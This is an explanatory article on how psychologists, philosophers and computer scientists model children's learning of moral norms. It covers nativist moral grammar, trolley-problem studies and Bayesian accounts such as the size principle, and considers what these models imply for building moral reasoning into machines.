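# Modelling how humans learn moral norms as a route to machine moral reasoning

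## What it means to model moral learning, and why anyone would build it into a machine

Moral learning is the process by which people come to tell right from wrong, starting from what others around them do, say, praise and punish. Psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists have modelled this process with programs or sets of equations that take in the kind of evidence a child gets and produce the kind of judgements a child makes. Some of them want to build such a model into a machine so that it can judge cases its builders did not anticipate. The field is fairly young. Cushman, Kumar and Railton (2017), in *Moral Learning*, reviewed a special issue of the journal *Cognition* on the subject and remarked that fifteen years of work on how moral judgement operates had overshadowed the question of how people learn it.

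### A few cases, and then all the others

A small child hits her brother, and her father takes her hand and says no. Another day she watches her mother cut a cake into equal pieces. From limited experiences like these, she forms moral opinions about people she has never met, in situations nobody has shown her.

Dahl and Srinivasan (2026), in *Moral Development*, a survey for the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, give rough ages for the change. By their first birthday, infants help and hit other people increasingly often, and their families signal strong encouragement or disapproval. By their third birthday, children often protest when one puppet destroys another's property, and they judge that hitting is wrong because it causes harm. Three- and four-year-olds typically add that hitting would be wrong even if there were no rule against it, and even if adults had allowed it. A child who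 had only memorized what adults forbid would have no reason to say that.

Children have little evidence from which to learn moral principles. According to *Learning a commonsense moral theory* (Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2017), they rarely hear anyone state an abstract moral principle, let alone say how much it matters relative to another. They get rewards and punishments for their own acts, and they see adults make decisions that reflect the adults' principles only indirectly and with a good deal of noise. Yet the principles children learn have to cover strangers, and situations that neither they nor anyone they know has been in.

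A moral judgement is a verdict that an act, a rule or a person is right, wrong, permitted or required. A norm is a rule about what people may or must do, which members of a group expect each other to follow. The entry on normativity in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguishes norms from preferences. A norm applies to anyone in the same position, including the person judging, and it usually holds only in some contexts. Hitting is allowed in a boxing match, for example. A child therefore has to learn when and to whom a rule applies, as well as what it forbids.

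Social learning is learning from what other people do, say, teach, praise or punish. According to the encyclopedia's entry on social learning, children do more than copy. They ask questions and decide whom to trust, and even infants tend to imitate an action mainly when it looks like a sensible way to reach the goal. In some settings children also copy steps that plainly do nothing, which may help them pick up rituals and other practices whose purpose a newcomer cannot see.

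### Why every learner needs a bias

In the earlier example of the child who hit her brother, her father's "no" fits the rules "do not hit your brother", "do not hit anyone", "do not hurt anyone" and "do not hit people while Father is watching" equally well. Further corrections will rule out some of these rules, but never all the candidates at once.

Suppose there are ten situations in which the child might hit someone, and she has been told clearly whether hitting is allowed in four of them. Each of the other six could go either way, so 2⁶ = 64 complete rulebooks agree with everything she has seen. For each of those six situations, 32 of the rulebooks forbid hitting and 32 allow it. If she treats all the rulebooks as equally good, she has no reason to expect one answer over the other. A fifth answer would cut the number of rulebooks to 32, but they would still split evenly on each remaining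 situation. She can favour one answer only by preferring some rulebooks to others for reasons that do not come from the ten situations.

Computer scientists call such a preference an inductive bias. The usual definition, which Gordon and desJardins quote from Tom Mitchell in 1980, is "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from strict agreement with the observed cases. The term is neutral. A preference for simple rules is a bias, and so is a tendency to notice who got hurt. An evolved bias is an inductive bias or a drive that natural selection put in place before the individual learned anything.

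Every learner has some inductive bias, but it is a much stronger claim that children have an evolved bias with specifically moral content. The best-known support for this claim is the argument from the poverty of the stimulus, which Noam Chomsky first made about language. As Lasnik and Lidz (2016) state it, our experience far underdetermines our knowledge, so our biological endowment must account for much of what we come to know. Applied to morals, the argument would be that children come to know a certain principle, that learning it from data alone would require a certain kind of evidence, and that children do not encounter that evidence. The conclusion would be that something other than the data supplied the principle, or at least the readiness to find it.

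John Mikhail, a legal scholar, defends the moral version in *The Poverty of the Moral Stimulus*, a reply to an essay by Chandra Sripada. Mikhail thinks Sripada mistook what children learn. If they learned only simple commands such as "share your toys", teaching might well be enough. But Mikhail argues that even young children's moral competence looks more like a developed legal code, with abstract theories of crime, tort, contract and agency, and that they could not have acquired it through instruction or imitation. He concludes that there are grounds for thinking this knowledge may be innate.

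I expect the second step to be the weakest part of the argument, for both language and morals, because how much evidence a learner needs depends on what kind of learner it is.

Lasnik and Lidz discuss learners who use indirect negative evidence. If a grammar allowed a certain kind of sentence, such a learner would expect to hear it eventually, so its continued absence counts against that grammar. A child can learn moral rules in the same way. If she has often seen adults scold someone for taking things, but never for borrowing with permission, she has some evidence that borrowing with permission is allowed, even though nobody has said so. Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum accept that the moral stimulus is poor, but they explain much of what children learn through powerful general inference, and build in little that is moral beyond a disposition to give some weight to other people's welfare.

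### Bayes' rule

Many of these models describe the learner with Bayes' rule, a result in probability theory that tells a reasoner how to revise beliefs in the light of data. For a hypothesis h and data d it reads:

P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) / Σ P(d | h′) × P(h′)

P(h) is the prior, the plausibility of the hypothesis before seeing the data. P(d | h) is the likelihood, the probability of seeing those data if the hypothesis were true. P(h | d) is the posterior, the plausibility of the hypothesis after seeing the data. The sum in the denominator runs over all the hypotheses h′ under consideration and makes the posteriors add up to one.

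The entry on Bayesian models in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives this example. You look out of the window in summer and see grey clouds. The day may turn out sunny, it may rain, or a forest fire may be burning nearby. Sunny days are the most common and fires the rarest. Grey skies are unlikely on a sunny day and about equally likely with rain or fire. The calculation below uses made-up figures consistent with these assumptions.

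| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood of grey clouds | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny day | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.070 | 0.23 |
| Rain | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.224 | 0.72 |
| Forest fire | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.016 | 0.05 |

Rain is the most probable explanation because it is plausible to begin with and also fits what you see. Fire fits equally well, but it is less probable because its prior is low.

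The data enter this formula only through the likelihood, so the prior captures everything else that makes a learner favour one hypothesis over another. It is the learner's inductive bias in numerical form. The prior can be innate, but it can also come from earlier experience or a general preference for simpler hypotheses. Researchers can also use the formula to infer people's priors by giving them different data and seeing which hypotheses they choose.

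A Bayesian model describes which conclusions the evidence supports, given certain starting assumptions, but not how a brain reaches them, so it doesn't require a child to multiply probabilities in her head. One objection to these models is that people often neglect the prior when they estimate probabilities, as Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed in the 1970s. Defenders reply that the models do better on tasks such as sorting objects into categories or spotting causes. Another objection is that a modeller who can choose the prior freely can fit a great deal of behaviour after the fact. Modellers can address this by measuring the prior independently or testing it in a new experiment, but this is harder for morals than for weather, where they can count the rainy days.

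### From evolved bias to machine

According to this research programme, natural selection gave human learners certain biases and drives. They use these to learn norms from social evidence, then judge new cases by those norms. A machine that started with similar biases and received similar evidence could then reproduce their judgements.

*Computational foundations of human social intelligence* (Kleiman-Weiner, 2018), a doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), addresses all the human links: evolution, childhood, and the moment of decision. For the evolutionary link, Kleiman-Weiner's précis of the thesis describes a simulation in which no two interactions had the same costs and benefits. A fixed strategy such as tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move, does not specify what to do in a new game. Agents that inferred why others had acted, and preferred to help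 those who shared their own strategy, could apply what they learned in one game to the next, and cooperation evolved among them. They also beat the standard strategies in the repeated game those strategies were designed for. The simulation shows that selection could favour minds that infer intentions, but not whether it did so in human evolution.

The idea of educating a machine like a child is much older than these models. In the paper that introduced the imitation game, Turing (1950) estimated that about sixty programmers working for fifty years might write a program for an adult mind by hand. As a quicker method, he suggested writing a program for a child's mind and then educating it. He compared the structure of the child machine to hereditary material, changes in it to mutation, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection, except that an experimenter who can trace a weakness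 to its cause doesn't have to wait for a chance mutation to fix it.

Turing hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". People who accept the poverty of the stimulus argument will doubt this. Turing thought that rewards and punishments would not be enough to teach a machine, and that it would need language as well. If the teacher had no other way to communicate, the amount of information reaching the pupil could not exceed the number of rewards and punishments. A child learning a poem this way would have to guess the text and be hit for every wrong guess. Turing also expected the teacher to be largely ignorant of what was going on inside the pupil, which is a more serious drawback when the lessons are moral.

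The idea has recently returned under its old description. Drechsler and Plump (2026), in *Formal Raising*, start from Turing and from a proposal by Aydin and colleagues called model raising. Developers of language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text and then tuned to answer and act, mostly instil capabilities first and values afterwards. Aydin and colleagues propose instilling values from the start of training. Drechsler and Plump add explicit properties, ranked by priority, that a program can check. If an attacker asks where someone is hiding, their program selects a lie over the truth because protecting life ranks above truthfulness, so the case needs no special exception. But a person still has to write the ranking, which a model of moral learning would ideally learn from experience.

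A practical reason to build moral learning into a machine is that no set of rules of conduct can cover every eventuality, as Turing granted. His example was a traffic light that shows red and green together. A machine that acts among people will keep meeting such cases, and people handle many of them without special instruction.

At MIT, Joshua Tenenbaum, Max Kleiman-Weiner and Sydney Levine worked on the problem from July 2018 to July 2021, with $228,250 in funding according to Kleiman-Weiner's curriculum vitae. Philosophers have long treated three theories as rivals: deontology, which judges acts by duties and rules; consequentialism, which judges them by their results; and contractualism, which asks what the people concerned could agree to. Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Reverse-Engineering the Moral Mind* page describes the team's hypothesis that a single computational model combining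 elements of all three could predict human moral thinking and remain open to inspection. The team planned to test the model's detailed predictions in large online experiments. They aimed to make moral psychology more computational and to develop machines that could serve people as "partners in thought".

### Explaining judgement and judging well

Modelling moral learning can serve a scientific aim, explaining why people judge as they do, and an engineering aim, making machines judge well. Levine, Cushman and colleagues, in *Engineering and reverse-engineering morality*, gave each aim its own session at a workshop they organised, and hoped to join the two into one computational science of morality.

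A model can describe human morality accurately without showing how a machine should act. Suppose a model predicts exactly how far the people of some town favour their relatives when they hand out jobs. It would succeed as science, but that would not settle whether a machine should hand out jobs the same way. Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum point out that some societies regard such favouritism as corruption and others as a duty. The encyclopedia's entry on morality makes a similar distinction, defining the word as either what people consider good or what actually is good. Cognitive science has mostly studied the first, and what people approve of does not by itself establish what they ought to approve of.

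Good engineering doesn't have to wait for the science, either. In an interview for Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, Tenenbaum compared the work to aerodynamics, which lets someone who understands it build planes, rockets and balloons, not just big birds. The comparison supports studying people, since it assumes that there are general principles to find, but it also allows that a machine which judges well might look very little like a child. At the workshop, Sholei Croom, a graduate student in psychology, questioned whether such principles hold. Croom argued that computational models have predicted individual behaviour in isolated experiments but tend to fail in wider social settings, where power and history matter, and that they risk entrenching the assumption that everyone thinks in one universal way. If that is right, a model could pass its laboratory tests and still be a poor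 guide for a machine at work in a hospital or a court, so the choice of test is important.

Researchers who accept some version of the chain disagree about what each step involves. Mikhail and other nativists hold that people have an innate moral grammar, a set of unconscious principles that goes well beyond anything they were taught. Shaun Nichols, a philosopher, holds that children rationally infer the content and scope of moral rules from a few examples. Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum think children mainly learn how much weight to give to the welfare of different people, themselves included. On another view, moral judgement comes from reward learning, which innate social drives steer towards other people and their approval. Gillian Hadfield, a professor of law, looks beyond the individual mind to the community, and asks how people sustain a system in which norms can arise and last.

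## The view that moral rules are innate

Moral nativists think children are born with the rules of moral judgement, or with most of what they need to build them. On this view, people make moral judgements much as English speakers judge grammar. They know at once that "Him loves her" is wrong, though few could say why. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Cognitive Science*, nativism is perhaps the most influential account to combine innate and cultural factors in moral judgement. Its best-known defenders are Mikhail, the philosopher Susan Dwyer and the psychologist Marc Hauser.

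### Rawls's comparison with grammar

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the political philosopher John Rawls compared describing our sense of justice to describing a native speaker's sense of grammar. Linguists look for explicit principles that sort sentences as the speaker would, and those principles are far more elaborate than the ones in school grammar books. Rawls saw no reason to assume that "familiar common sense precepts" would be enough to describe our sense of justice.

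In *Reviving Rawls's Linguistic Analogy*, Hauser, Young and Cushman (2008) built a research programme on this remark. They distinguish operative principles, which produce a person's judgements, from expressed principles, which the person can state. A baseball fielder who runs to the right spot to catch a ball has operative knowledge of its path, and an equation for the path would be of little use to him during the game.

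The weak version of their thesis, which is hard to deny, is that something in the mind must work out who did what to whom, and whether on purpose, before anyone can feel or reason about it. In the strong version, this unconscious analysis also produces the moral judgement, and emotion and reasoning come afterwards. Mikhail (2007), in *Universal moral grammar*, adds that the faculty behind such judgements is innate and resembles the language faculty in some respects. He thinks the evidence offers "at least modest support" for this, though none of it is conclusive.

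### How Mikhail's model reaches a verdict

Mikhail wants to establish what a mind must compute to judge as people do, and only then ask how the brain does it. He takes this order from the vision scientist David Marr, whom he quotes at length in slides for a talk at the University of Pennsylvania (Mikhail, 2017).

His main test cases are trolley problems, philosophers' puzzles about runaway trains. In the bystander case, a train is about to kill five people, and a bystander can pull a switch that sends it down a side track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge case, the only way to stop the train is to push a large man off a bridge into its path. Most people accept pulling the switch and reject pushing the man. Neither "killing is wrong" nor "save as many as you can" explains the difference, because the first rule would forbid both acts and the second would allow both.

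Mikhail's model converts a story into a structured description of the act before reaching a verdict. It orders the events in time and breaks verbs such as "kill" into an act and a result to identify what caused what. It marks a death as bad and the prevention of a death as good. Then it infers what the agent intends by assuming that he is after the good result and not the bad one. It classifies anything on the causal path from his first movement to that goal as a means, and anything that branches off the path as a side effect. Finally, it applies the legal label "battery" to harmful contact with people who have not consented, and "homicide" to causing a death.

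Mikhail's 2011 book, *Elements of Moral Cognition*, formally defines these links. When someone kills a person by pulling a switch, the pulling "K-generates" the killing if he knows he will kill the person, and "I-generates" it if he intends to.

The rules then apply to the finished description. In simplified form they are:

- An act is forbidden if it includes battery or homicide and the principle of double effect does not justify it.
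- The principle of double effect justifies such an act if the agent does not intend the battery or homicide, does intend the good result, the good outweighs the bad, and no better option exists.
- An act is permissible if no rule forbids it. Mikhail calls this the principle of natural liberty.

| | Bystander case | Footbridge case |
|---|---|---|
| Path from movement to goal | Pull switch, train turns, five live | Push man, train hits him, train stops, five live |
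| Battery | Side effect | Means |
| Homicide | Side effect | Side effect |
| Does the good outweigh the bad? | Yes | Yes |
| Better option? | None | None |
| Verdict | Permissible | Forbidden |

The man's death counts as a side effect even on the footbridge, because the pusher needs the man's body to stop the train, but the five would still be safe if the man survived. A rule against intentional killing alone might therefore not forbid the push. But the pusher does intend the collision, which is battery, so the model needs a rule about contact as well as one about death.

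### What people say, and what they can explain

For *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications* (2007), Hauser, Cushman and colleagues put several of these dilemmas on a public website, where about 5,000 people answered them between September 2003 and January 2004. In one, a passenger called Denise can turn the train onto a side track. In another, Frank can shove a man off a footbridge. To keep earlier dilemmas from influencing the results, the researchers compared only each person's first answer. This comparison included 2,646 people. Among those who read about Denise, 89% said it was permissible for her to turn the train, while 11% of those who read about Frank said it was permissible for him to shove the man.

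Frank also touches his victim and creates a new danger, and either fact might explain the result. The researchers therefore wrote two further cases that differ only in whether the harm is a means. Ned and Oscar can each throw a switch that sends the train onto a side track, where a heavy object will slow it down. In Ned's case the object is a man, while in Oscar's case a man is standing in front of the object. Without the man, Ned's plan would fail and Oscar's would still work. Among 2,612 people, 56% allowed Ned to throw the switch and 72% allowed Oscar.

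That gap of 16 points is good evidence that the distinction between means and side effects influences some people. It is weaker evidence for Mikhail's rules, because they forbid what Ned does and most people allowed it. The rules predict the majority verdict in three of the four cases. A defender could say that something else, such as the number of people saved, overrode the rule in Ned's case, but they would then need a theory of when that happens.

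More people allowed Denise to act than allowed Frank to in all 36 groups that the researchers could test, defined by nationality, religion, age, education and so on. The percentages varied between groups. Among 31 Brazilians, 82% allowed Denise to act and 29% allowed Frank; among 18 American Indian or Alaskan Native respondents, the figures were 40% and 7%. Everyone in the sample read English and used the internet. Hauser, Young and Cushman also mention preliminary answers from the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, who judged similar stories about stampeding elephants much as the website's visitors judged the stories about trains.

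People were much worse at explaining their verdicts. The researchers examined the explanations of 597 people who had allowed Denise's act and forbidden Frank's. They accepted any explanation that named a real factual difference between the stories, even the sex of the person acting. After setting aside 267 answers that were blank or added facts to the story, they accepted only 30% of the remaining 330. The rate was 41% among people who had read moral philosophy and 27% among the others.

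The researchers wrote to people who had seen either the Ned or the Oscar case about 20 weeks earlier. Of the 207 who replied, 68 judged Oscar's act permissible and Ned's impermissible. Both coders accepted 23 of these 68 people's explanations as free of added assumptions, and only 3 of those 23 identified a difference between the cases.

The size of the gap between judgement and explanation depends a good deal on how the excluded answers are counted. Someone who wrote that people walking on a railway are reckless may have been reasoning consciously about a slightly different story. In the Denise and Frank comparison, the success rate would fall to about 17% if every excluded answer were counted as a failure, and rise to about 61% if every one were counted as a success. The upper figure is too high because some of the excluded answers were blank.

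The gap also varies from one principle to another. Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The role of conscious reasoning and intuition in moral judgment*, studied three principles: that harm is worse when caused by action rather than omission, as a means rather than a side effect, and with physical contact rather than without it. People read 32 scenarios, rated what the characters did, and explained their ratings. They generally cited action and contact, but not the difference between means and side effects. The action principle is a form of the doing/allowing distinction, the common view that causing a harm is worse than letting it happen. People seem well aware that they draw this distinction. The case for a hidden moral grammar therefore depends heavily on double effect, the principle that distinguishes means from side effects.

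### From unconscious to innate

People can follow a rule unconsciously without having been born with it, as anyone who has learned to ride a bicycle knows. To get from a hidden rule to an innate one, Mikhail relies on the argument from the poverty of the stimulus. Applied to double effect, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Children come to judge harm as a means more severely than the same harm as a side effect.
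2. To learn this from experience, they would need someone to state the principle, or enough cases to separate it from simpler rules.
3. They get neither.
4. Whatever children know and could not learn from experience must come from their own make-up.
5. So the principle, or a strong readiness to form it, is part of that make-up.

The website study gives some support to the claim that children never hear the principle, since parents who cannot state it cannot teach it in words. It gives much less support to the claim that children know the principle, because its youngest participants were about 13. Dwyer makes a similar argument from young children's ability to distinguish moral rules from conventions such as table manners, even though adults scold them for breaking either kind.

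### Switches for different cultures

Defenders of innate moral rules have to explain why moral codes differ so much if everyone has the same principles. They answer with an idea from Chomsky's linguistics called principles and parameters. All languages share the same principles but differ in their parameters, which work like switches that experience sets. For example, English puts the verb before its object and Japanese puts it after, and a child needs to hear only a few simple sentences to tell which order her family's language uses.

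A fixed moral principle might forbid killing, while switches determine the exceptions. Hauser, Young and Cushman give the example of honour killing. In some societies, they write, a wife's relatives are expected to kill her for adultery, while in the historical American South the husband was expected to do it. *The Fitness of Goodness* (2007), a review of Hauser's book *Moral Minds*, suggests that people who support capital punishment and oppose abortion could have a different setting on the same principle from people who hold the reverse views.

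Switches would make moral norms much easier for a child to learn. Suppose the principle against killing has three switches, which set whether it permits killing in self-defence, as punishment for murder, and for family honour. They allow 2³ = 8 moral codes. A child who sees her neighbours approve of one execution for murder can set the punishment switch for all such executions. Ten switches would allow 1,024 codes, and ten well-chosen observations could pick out one of them.

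If moral rules come from innate principles and switches, some moral codes should be impossible to learn, just as a fixed principle of grammar rules out some languages. Nobody can test this prediction without a list of the principles and switches. Hauser, Young and Cushman admit that moral psychologists are worse off than linguists were in the 1950s, because linguists had catalogued the details of the world's languages and there is nothing comparable for morals. Until such a list exists, a defender can explain any unexpected custom by adding another switch. Hauser, Young and Cushman also say that their analogy between morality and language does not depend on this particular theory of grammar, so it could still hold if the switches turned out not to exist.

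### What a machine would contain

A machine built on this view would have a converter that turns an event into a structure of acts, causes, intentions and side effects. It would also have a short list of rules, and settings for the community where it worked. It would not need a library of past verdicts, because the rules apply to any event that the converter can describe. Its builders could see which condition an act had failed, so the machine could give the explanation that 20 of the 23 people asked about Ned and Oscar could not.

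The converter would do most of the processing. The philosopher Ron Mallon, in a comment published with the essay by Hauser and colleagues, points out that people use general knowledge and their understanding of other minds to describe actions, including many of no moral interest. The largest part of a moral machine might therefore not be specific to morality.

Applying the rules also requires a way to tell whether the good outweighs the bad, which is much harder when comparing one death with fifty broken legs than when comparing five deaths with one. Rules about battery and homicide also don't cover everything people judge. Hauser, Young and Cushman acknowledge that a full theory must also handle rescue, the sharing of resources, and harmless acts that people condemn as disgusting. On matters such as stem cell research, they think most people have no ready intuition and have to reason from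 the details.

### Objections and replies

Mallon doubts that people's minds must contain a principle just because it fits their verdicts. The principle of double effect, for example, requires that the good outweigh the bad and that the agent not intend the bad. In a case Mallon borrows from Nichols, one mental system might compare outcomes while a separate system reacts to intended harm. Together they would produce the verdicts that fit the principle, although neither contains it. Mikhail can reply that his theory concerns what people compute and leaves open how they do it. But innateness is a claim about what the mind contains, so he cannot defend it solely by describing what people compute.

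Evidence from brain damage is difficult to reconcile with the strong version of the thesis, according to which people without normal emotional responses should still judge normally. Hauser, Young and Cushman describe work with six patients with damage to frontal regions of the brain. These patients judged several dilemmas as other people do, but they favoured a highly unpleasant act more than others did when it involved physical contact and would bring a much better outcome. Hauser, Young and Cushman conclude that emotion appears necessary for normal judgement in those cases.

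Another objection is that adults openly teach children morality but not grammar. Parents correct a two-year-old's conduct all day long without ever giving her lessons in where to put the verb. The philosopher Kim Sterelny argues that adults organise the environment in which children learn morals, and that no persuasive version of the poverty of the stimulus argument applies to moral learning. He agrees that the capacity to handle norms develops reliably and is probably an adaptation, but he disputes the built-in moral module. Mikhail replies, as he did to Sripada in *The Poverty of the Moral Stimulus*, that what children know is too much like a legal code for teaching to explain it.

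Hauser, Young and Cushman concede a related difference between morality and language. They suspect that people who learn about the principle of double effect may start to judge differently, whereas a linguist who discovers a rule of grammar goes on talking as before. If so, explicit discussion can influence people's moral rules more than grammar lessons influence their grammar, and the moral faculty is less isolated from conscious reasoning than the language faculty.

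Perhaps children can also learn the rules without being told them. *Learning Moral Rules* (Lopez, 2018) suggests that they infer distinctions, such as that between doing and allowing, from a few examples, using the same statistical learning that helps them learn words. A child might get a harsher scolding for taking another child's cookie than for refusing to share her own, and a few such episodes could teach her the doing/allowing distinction. *Do we have a unified moral faculty?* (Fu, 2023) also credits general learning, though not the Bayesian kind, and cites the performance of language models as further evidence against a specialised faculty.

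Lopez's example is comparatively easy, since adults can put the doing/allowing distinction into words and act on it in front of children. Family life probably offers far fewer pairs of harms that differ only in whether someone used the harm as a means. Nativists can also deny that a learning account is preferable whenever one is available. Margolis and Laurence, in *In Defense of Nativism*, argue that neither view should be the default, and showing that a child could learn a principle does not show that she did. Lopez agrees that the two explanations still need a proper comparison. One could begin by giving a general learner, with no moral principles built in, the sort of examples children get, and seeing whether it learns the principle of double effect.

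## The view that children infer moral rules from a few examples

Shaun Nichols and colleagues, including Lopez, have worked out what such a learner ought to conclude. In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016) argued that a principle from research on word learning could explain how children infer rules narrower than the utilitarian ones from scant, ambiguous evidence. In *Rational rules*, Nichols (2021) expanded this into a theory of how people acquire several parts of morality. He argues that children learn moral rules with the same general procedures they use to learn other things, so they don't need an innate moral grammar. He also argues that these procedures are sound, so a child who concludes from what she has seen that breaking a toy is worse than letting it break is reasoning well.

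### Three Dalmatians

*Learning Moral Rules* describes a finding about how children learn words. Three- and four-year-olds applied a new word to dogs in general when they heard it used for one Dalmatian, but only to Dalmatians when they heard it used for three. Both meanings fit the three examples, but if the word meant "dog", it would be a strange coincidence that every example was a Dalmatian.

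May's *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules* (2023) explains the idea with dice. A friend picks one die from a set of dice with six to ten sides each, rolls it twelve times, and gets a number below six every time. Any of the dice could produce these rolls, but the six-sided die is about 460 times as likely to do so as the ten-sided one ((10/6)¹² ≈ 460).

The general form of this reasoning is the size principle. Suppose that each example comes at random from the cases the rule covers, and that hypothesis h covers |h| kinds of case. The likelihood of n examples, all of which fit h, is then:

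P(d | h) = (1/|h|)ⁿ

If even one example falls outside h, the likelihood is zero.

Take a child who is learning a rule about broken toys. The narrow rule, "do not cause it", covers four kinds of case, such as throwing a toy or stamping on it. The wide rule, "do not cause it or allow it", covers those four and four more, such as watching a friend stamp on it. All the violations she has seen so far are cases of causing. With equal priors, her beliefs should change like this:

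| Examples of causing | Likelihood, narrow rule | Likelihood, wide rule | Odds for narrow rule | Posterior of narrow rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 2 to 1 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1/16 | 1/64 | 4 to 1 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 1/64 | 1/512 | 8 to 1 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 1/256 | 1/4,096 | 16 to 1 | 0.94 |

Nobody has told the child that letting a toy break is acceptable. She infers this because she has seen no examples of anyone being scolded for it. If her father then scolds someone for letting a toy break, she can immediately rule out the narrow rule, which forbids only breaking toys oneself, because that example could not have come from it.

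Nichols treats double effect in the same way. In May's illustration, a pupil might make a classmate cry to create a diversion, or as a side effect of setting off the fire alarm. The harms people intend are a subset of the harms they foresee, so a child who has seen blame only for intended harms should favour the narrower rule. This directly answers the argument from the poverty of the stimulus, because with the size principle a run of one-sided examples is enough to infer that rule.

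The principle of double effect also requires that the good outweigh the bad. A child who had only a rule against intended harm would not object if a driver hurrying to a party ran someone over, as long as he foresaw the death but did not intend it. She would also need a way to weigh outcomes, which the size principle does not provide.

### What adults say to children

The account depends on what children hear. According to May, Nichols relies on ordinary experience and a corpus of recorded conversations, which suggest that adults often tell children only what the children themselves should or shouldn't do. *Norms emerge through iterated learning* (Partington, Kamtekar and Nichols, 2025) also cites an analysis of a large corpus, in which parents tended to give young children categorical orders such as "Don't hit anybody with that."

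Child Trends' *Mothers' Social Regulatory Language to Young Children in Family Settings* (1994) summarises recordings of British mothers over six months. A quarter of what they said to their children regulated social conduct, most commonly through imperatives, and two-year-olds heard significantly more of it than four- and five-year-olds. But explicit moral teaching seems to be rare. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, cite an analysis of family conversation in which instruction about moral rules, when it occurred at all, was typically "no!" or "don't!". That analysis covered 1,333 moral conversations, all involving just two children.

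These figures support the claim that children hear a great many orders about their own conduct. Applying the size principle also requires knowing how many of the corrections concern harm that a child caused and how many concern harm that she let happen. An imperative can be about either. "Don't hit" forbids an act, while "shut the gate or the dog will get out" makes the child responsible for something she might allow. May points out that adults, too, often wrong each other by omission or as a side effect, through unpaid debts, unwashed dishes and forgotten birthdays. If children hear plenty of complaints of this kind, they should learn wide rules in those areas, and a good theory has to explain both wide and narrow rules.

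### Teaching people made-up rules

Nichols and his colleagues also tested how people generalise from violations of unfamiliar rules. *Learning social rules (2016)*, a blog post about their paper, reports that when every example was of someone doing something that caused a certain outcome, participants applied the rule to other acts with similar outcomes. They applied it to people who merely failed to prevent the outcome only when the examples included omissions.

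The size principle predicts this pattern, but the participants already knew many rules, so they might have expected a new rule to be about acts regardless of the statistics of the examples.

Partington, Nichols and Kushnir separated the two possibilities by varying the size of the hypotheses about whom a rule covers, rather than what it covers. Participants saw an island with two invented groups, the Hibbles and the Glerks. About a third of each group wore an item of clothing, such as a ribbon. Participants then watched a video in which four ribbon-wearers, all from one group, were identified as breaking a rule. If that group makes up only 20% of the island, a rule just for that group is a much smaller hypothesis than a rule for everyone, and the four violations are strong evidence for it. If the group makes up 80%, they are weak evidence.

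The table gives the percentage of judgements that extended the rule to the other group, next to the prediction for a Bayesian learner with equal priors.

| Share of island in the group with violations | Unbiased learner | Adults | Children aged 5 to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | under 1% | 28% | 52% |
| 50% | 6% | 39% | not tested |
| 80% | 29% | 48% | 55% |

Adults moved in the predicted direction, but they extended the rule far more readily than the model did. Partington and colleagues suggest that people start with a prior in favour of rules that apply to everyone. But a single fixed prior doesn't fit the figures well. If the percentages stand for posterior probabilities, the adults would need prior odds of about 240 to 1 for such a rule when the group was small, but only about 2 to 1 when it was large. Assuming that adults reasoned in different ways comes closer. If 28% of them ignored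 the groups and the rest followed the unbiased model, the three figures would be 28%, 32% and 49%.

The children's results are more of a problem for Nichols. Seven- and eight-year-olds applied the rule to everyone in 24% of usable trials when the group was small and 55% when it was large. Five- and six-year-olds did so about equally often for small and large groups, in 62% and 58% of trials. Yet children draw moral distinctions well before they are seven. If they learn those distinctions by using the size principle, they should be able to use it earlier.

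Some evidence suggests that young children seem to have the statistical ability needed to infer rules from a few examples, but it is uncertain whether they use it when they learn rules. The younger children's judgements didn't vary with group size, but the rules they stated in their own words did. Partington and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which someone picked blue flowers out of a box that held mostly red circles, and three- and four-year-olds inferred that the person preferred blue flowers.

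### Expecting the next rule to be like the last

In the worked example, one violation gave odds of only 2 to 1 for the narrow rule. But in the 2016 experiments, participants inferred an act-based rule, which prohibits causing an outcome but not allowing it, from a single example of someone intentionally causing the outcome. They must already have had a strong prior for act-based rules, which nativists would say is innate.

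Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, propose that people learn this bias as an overhypothesis, a term from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Suppose you open several bags of marbles and find that each contains only one colour. When you draw a blue marble from a new bag, you expect the rest to be blue, even though you have never seen a bag of blue marbles, because you have learned something about bags in general. In the same way, a child who has learned many act-based rules could come to expect the next rule to be act-based too.

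Laplace's rule of succession, a formula from probability theory, shows how strong such an expectation could become. If k of the n rules learned so far were act-based, the formula gives a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) that the next one will be too. After 20 rules, all act-based, that probability is 21/22, or odds of 21 to 1. One violation of the kind in the worked example would double the odds to 42 to 1, a posterior probability of 0.98.

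Ayars and Nichols ran three studies to see whether people form overhypotheses about rules:

- In the first, participants learned either three act-based rules or three consequence-based rules, which prohibited allowing an outcome. They then learned a new rule. Those who had learned the consequence-based rules were more likely to think that it prohibited allowing the outcome.
- In the second, participants learned either one consequence-based rule or three. Those who had learned three were more likely to expect the new rule to be consequence-based. This makes it harder to argue that the first result came merely from reminding people that such rules exist.
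- In the third, participants saw examples of laws that were either act-based or accident-based. An accident-based law imposes strict liability, so a person breaks it even by causing the outcome accidentally. Participants who had seen the accident-based laws were more likely to think that a new rule covered accidents.

If people's expectations change with the rules they have just learned, their usual preference for act-based rules could have come from learning many such rules in childhood. Ayars and Nichols claim only that it might have. They are right to be cautious, because a learner with an innate preference that evidence could override would behave the same way in all three studies.

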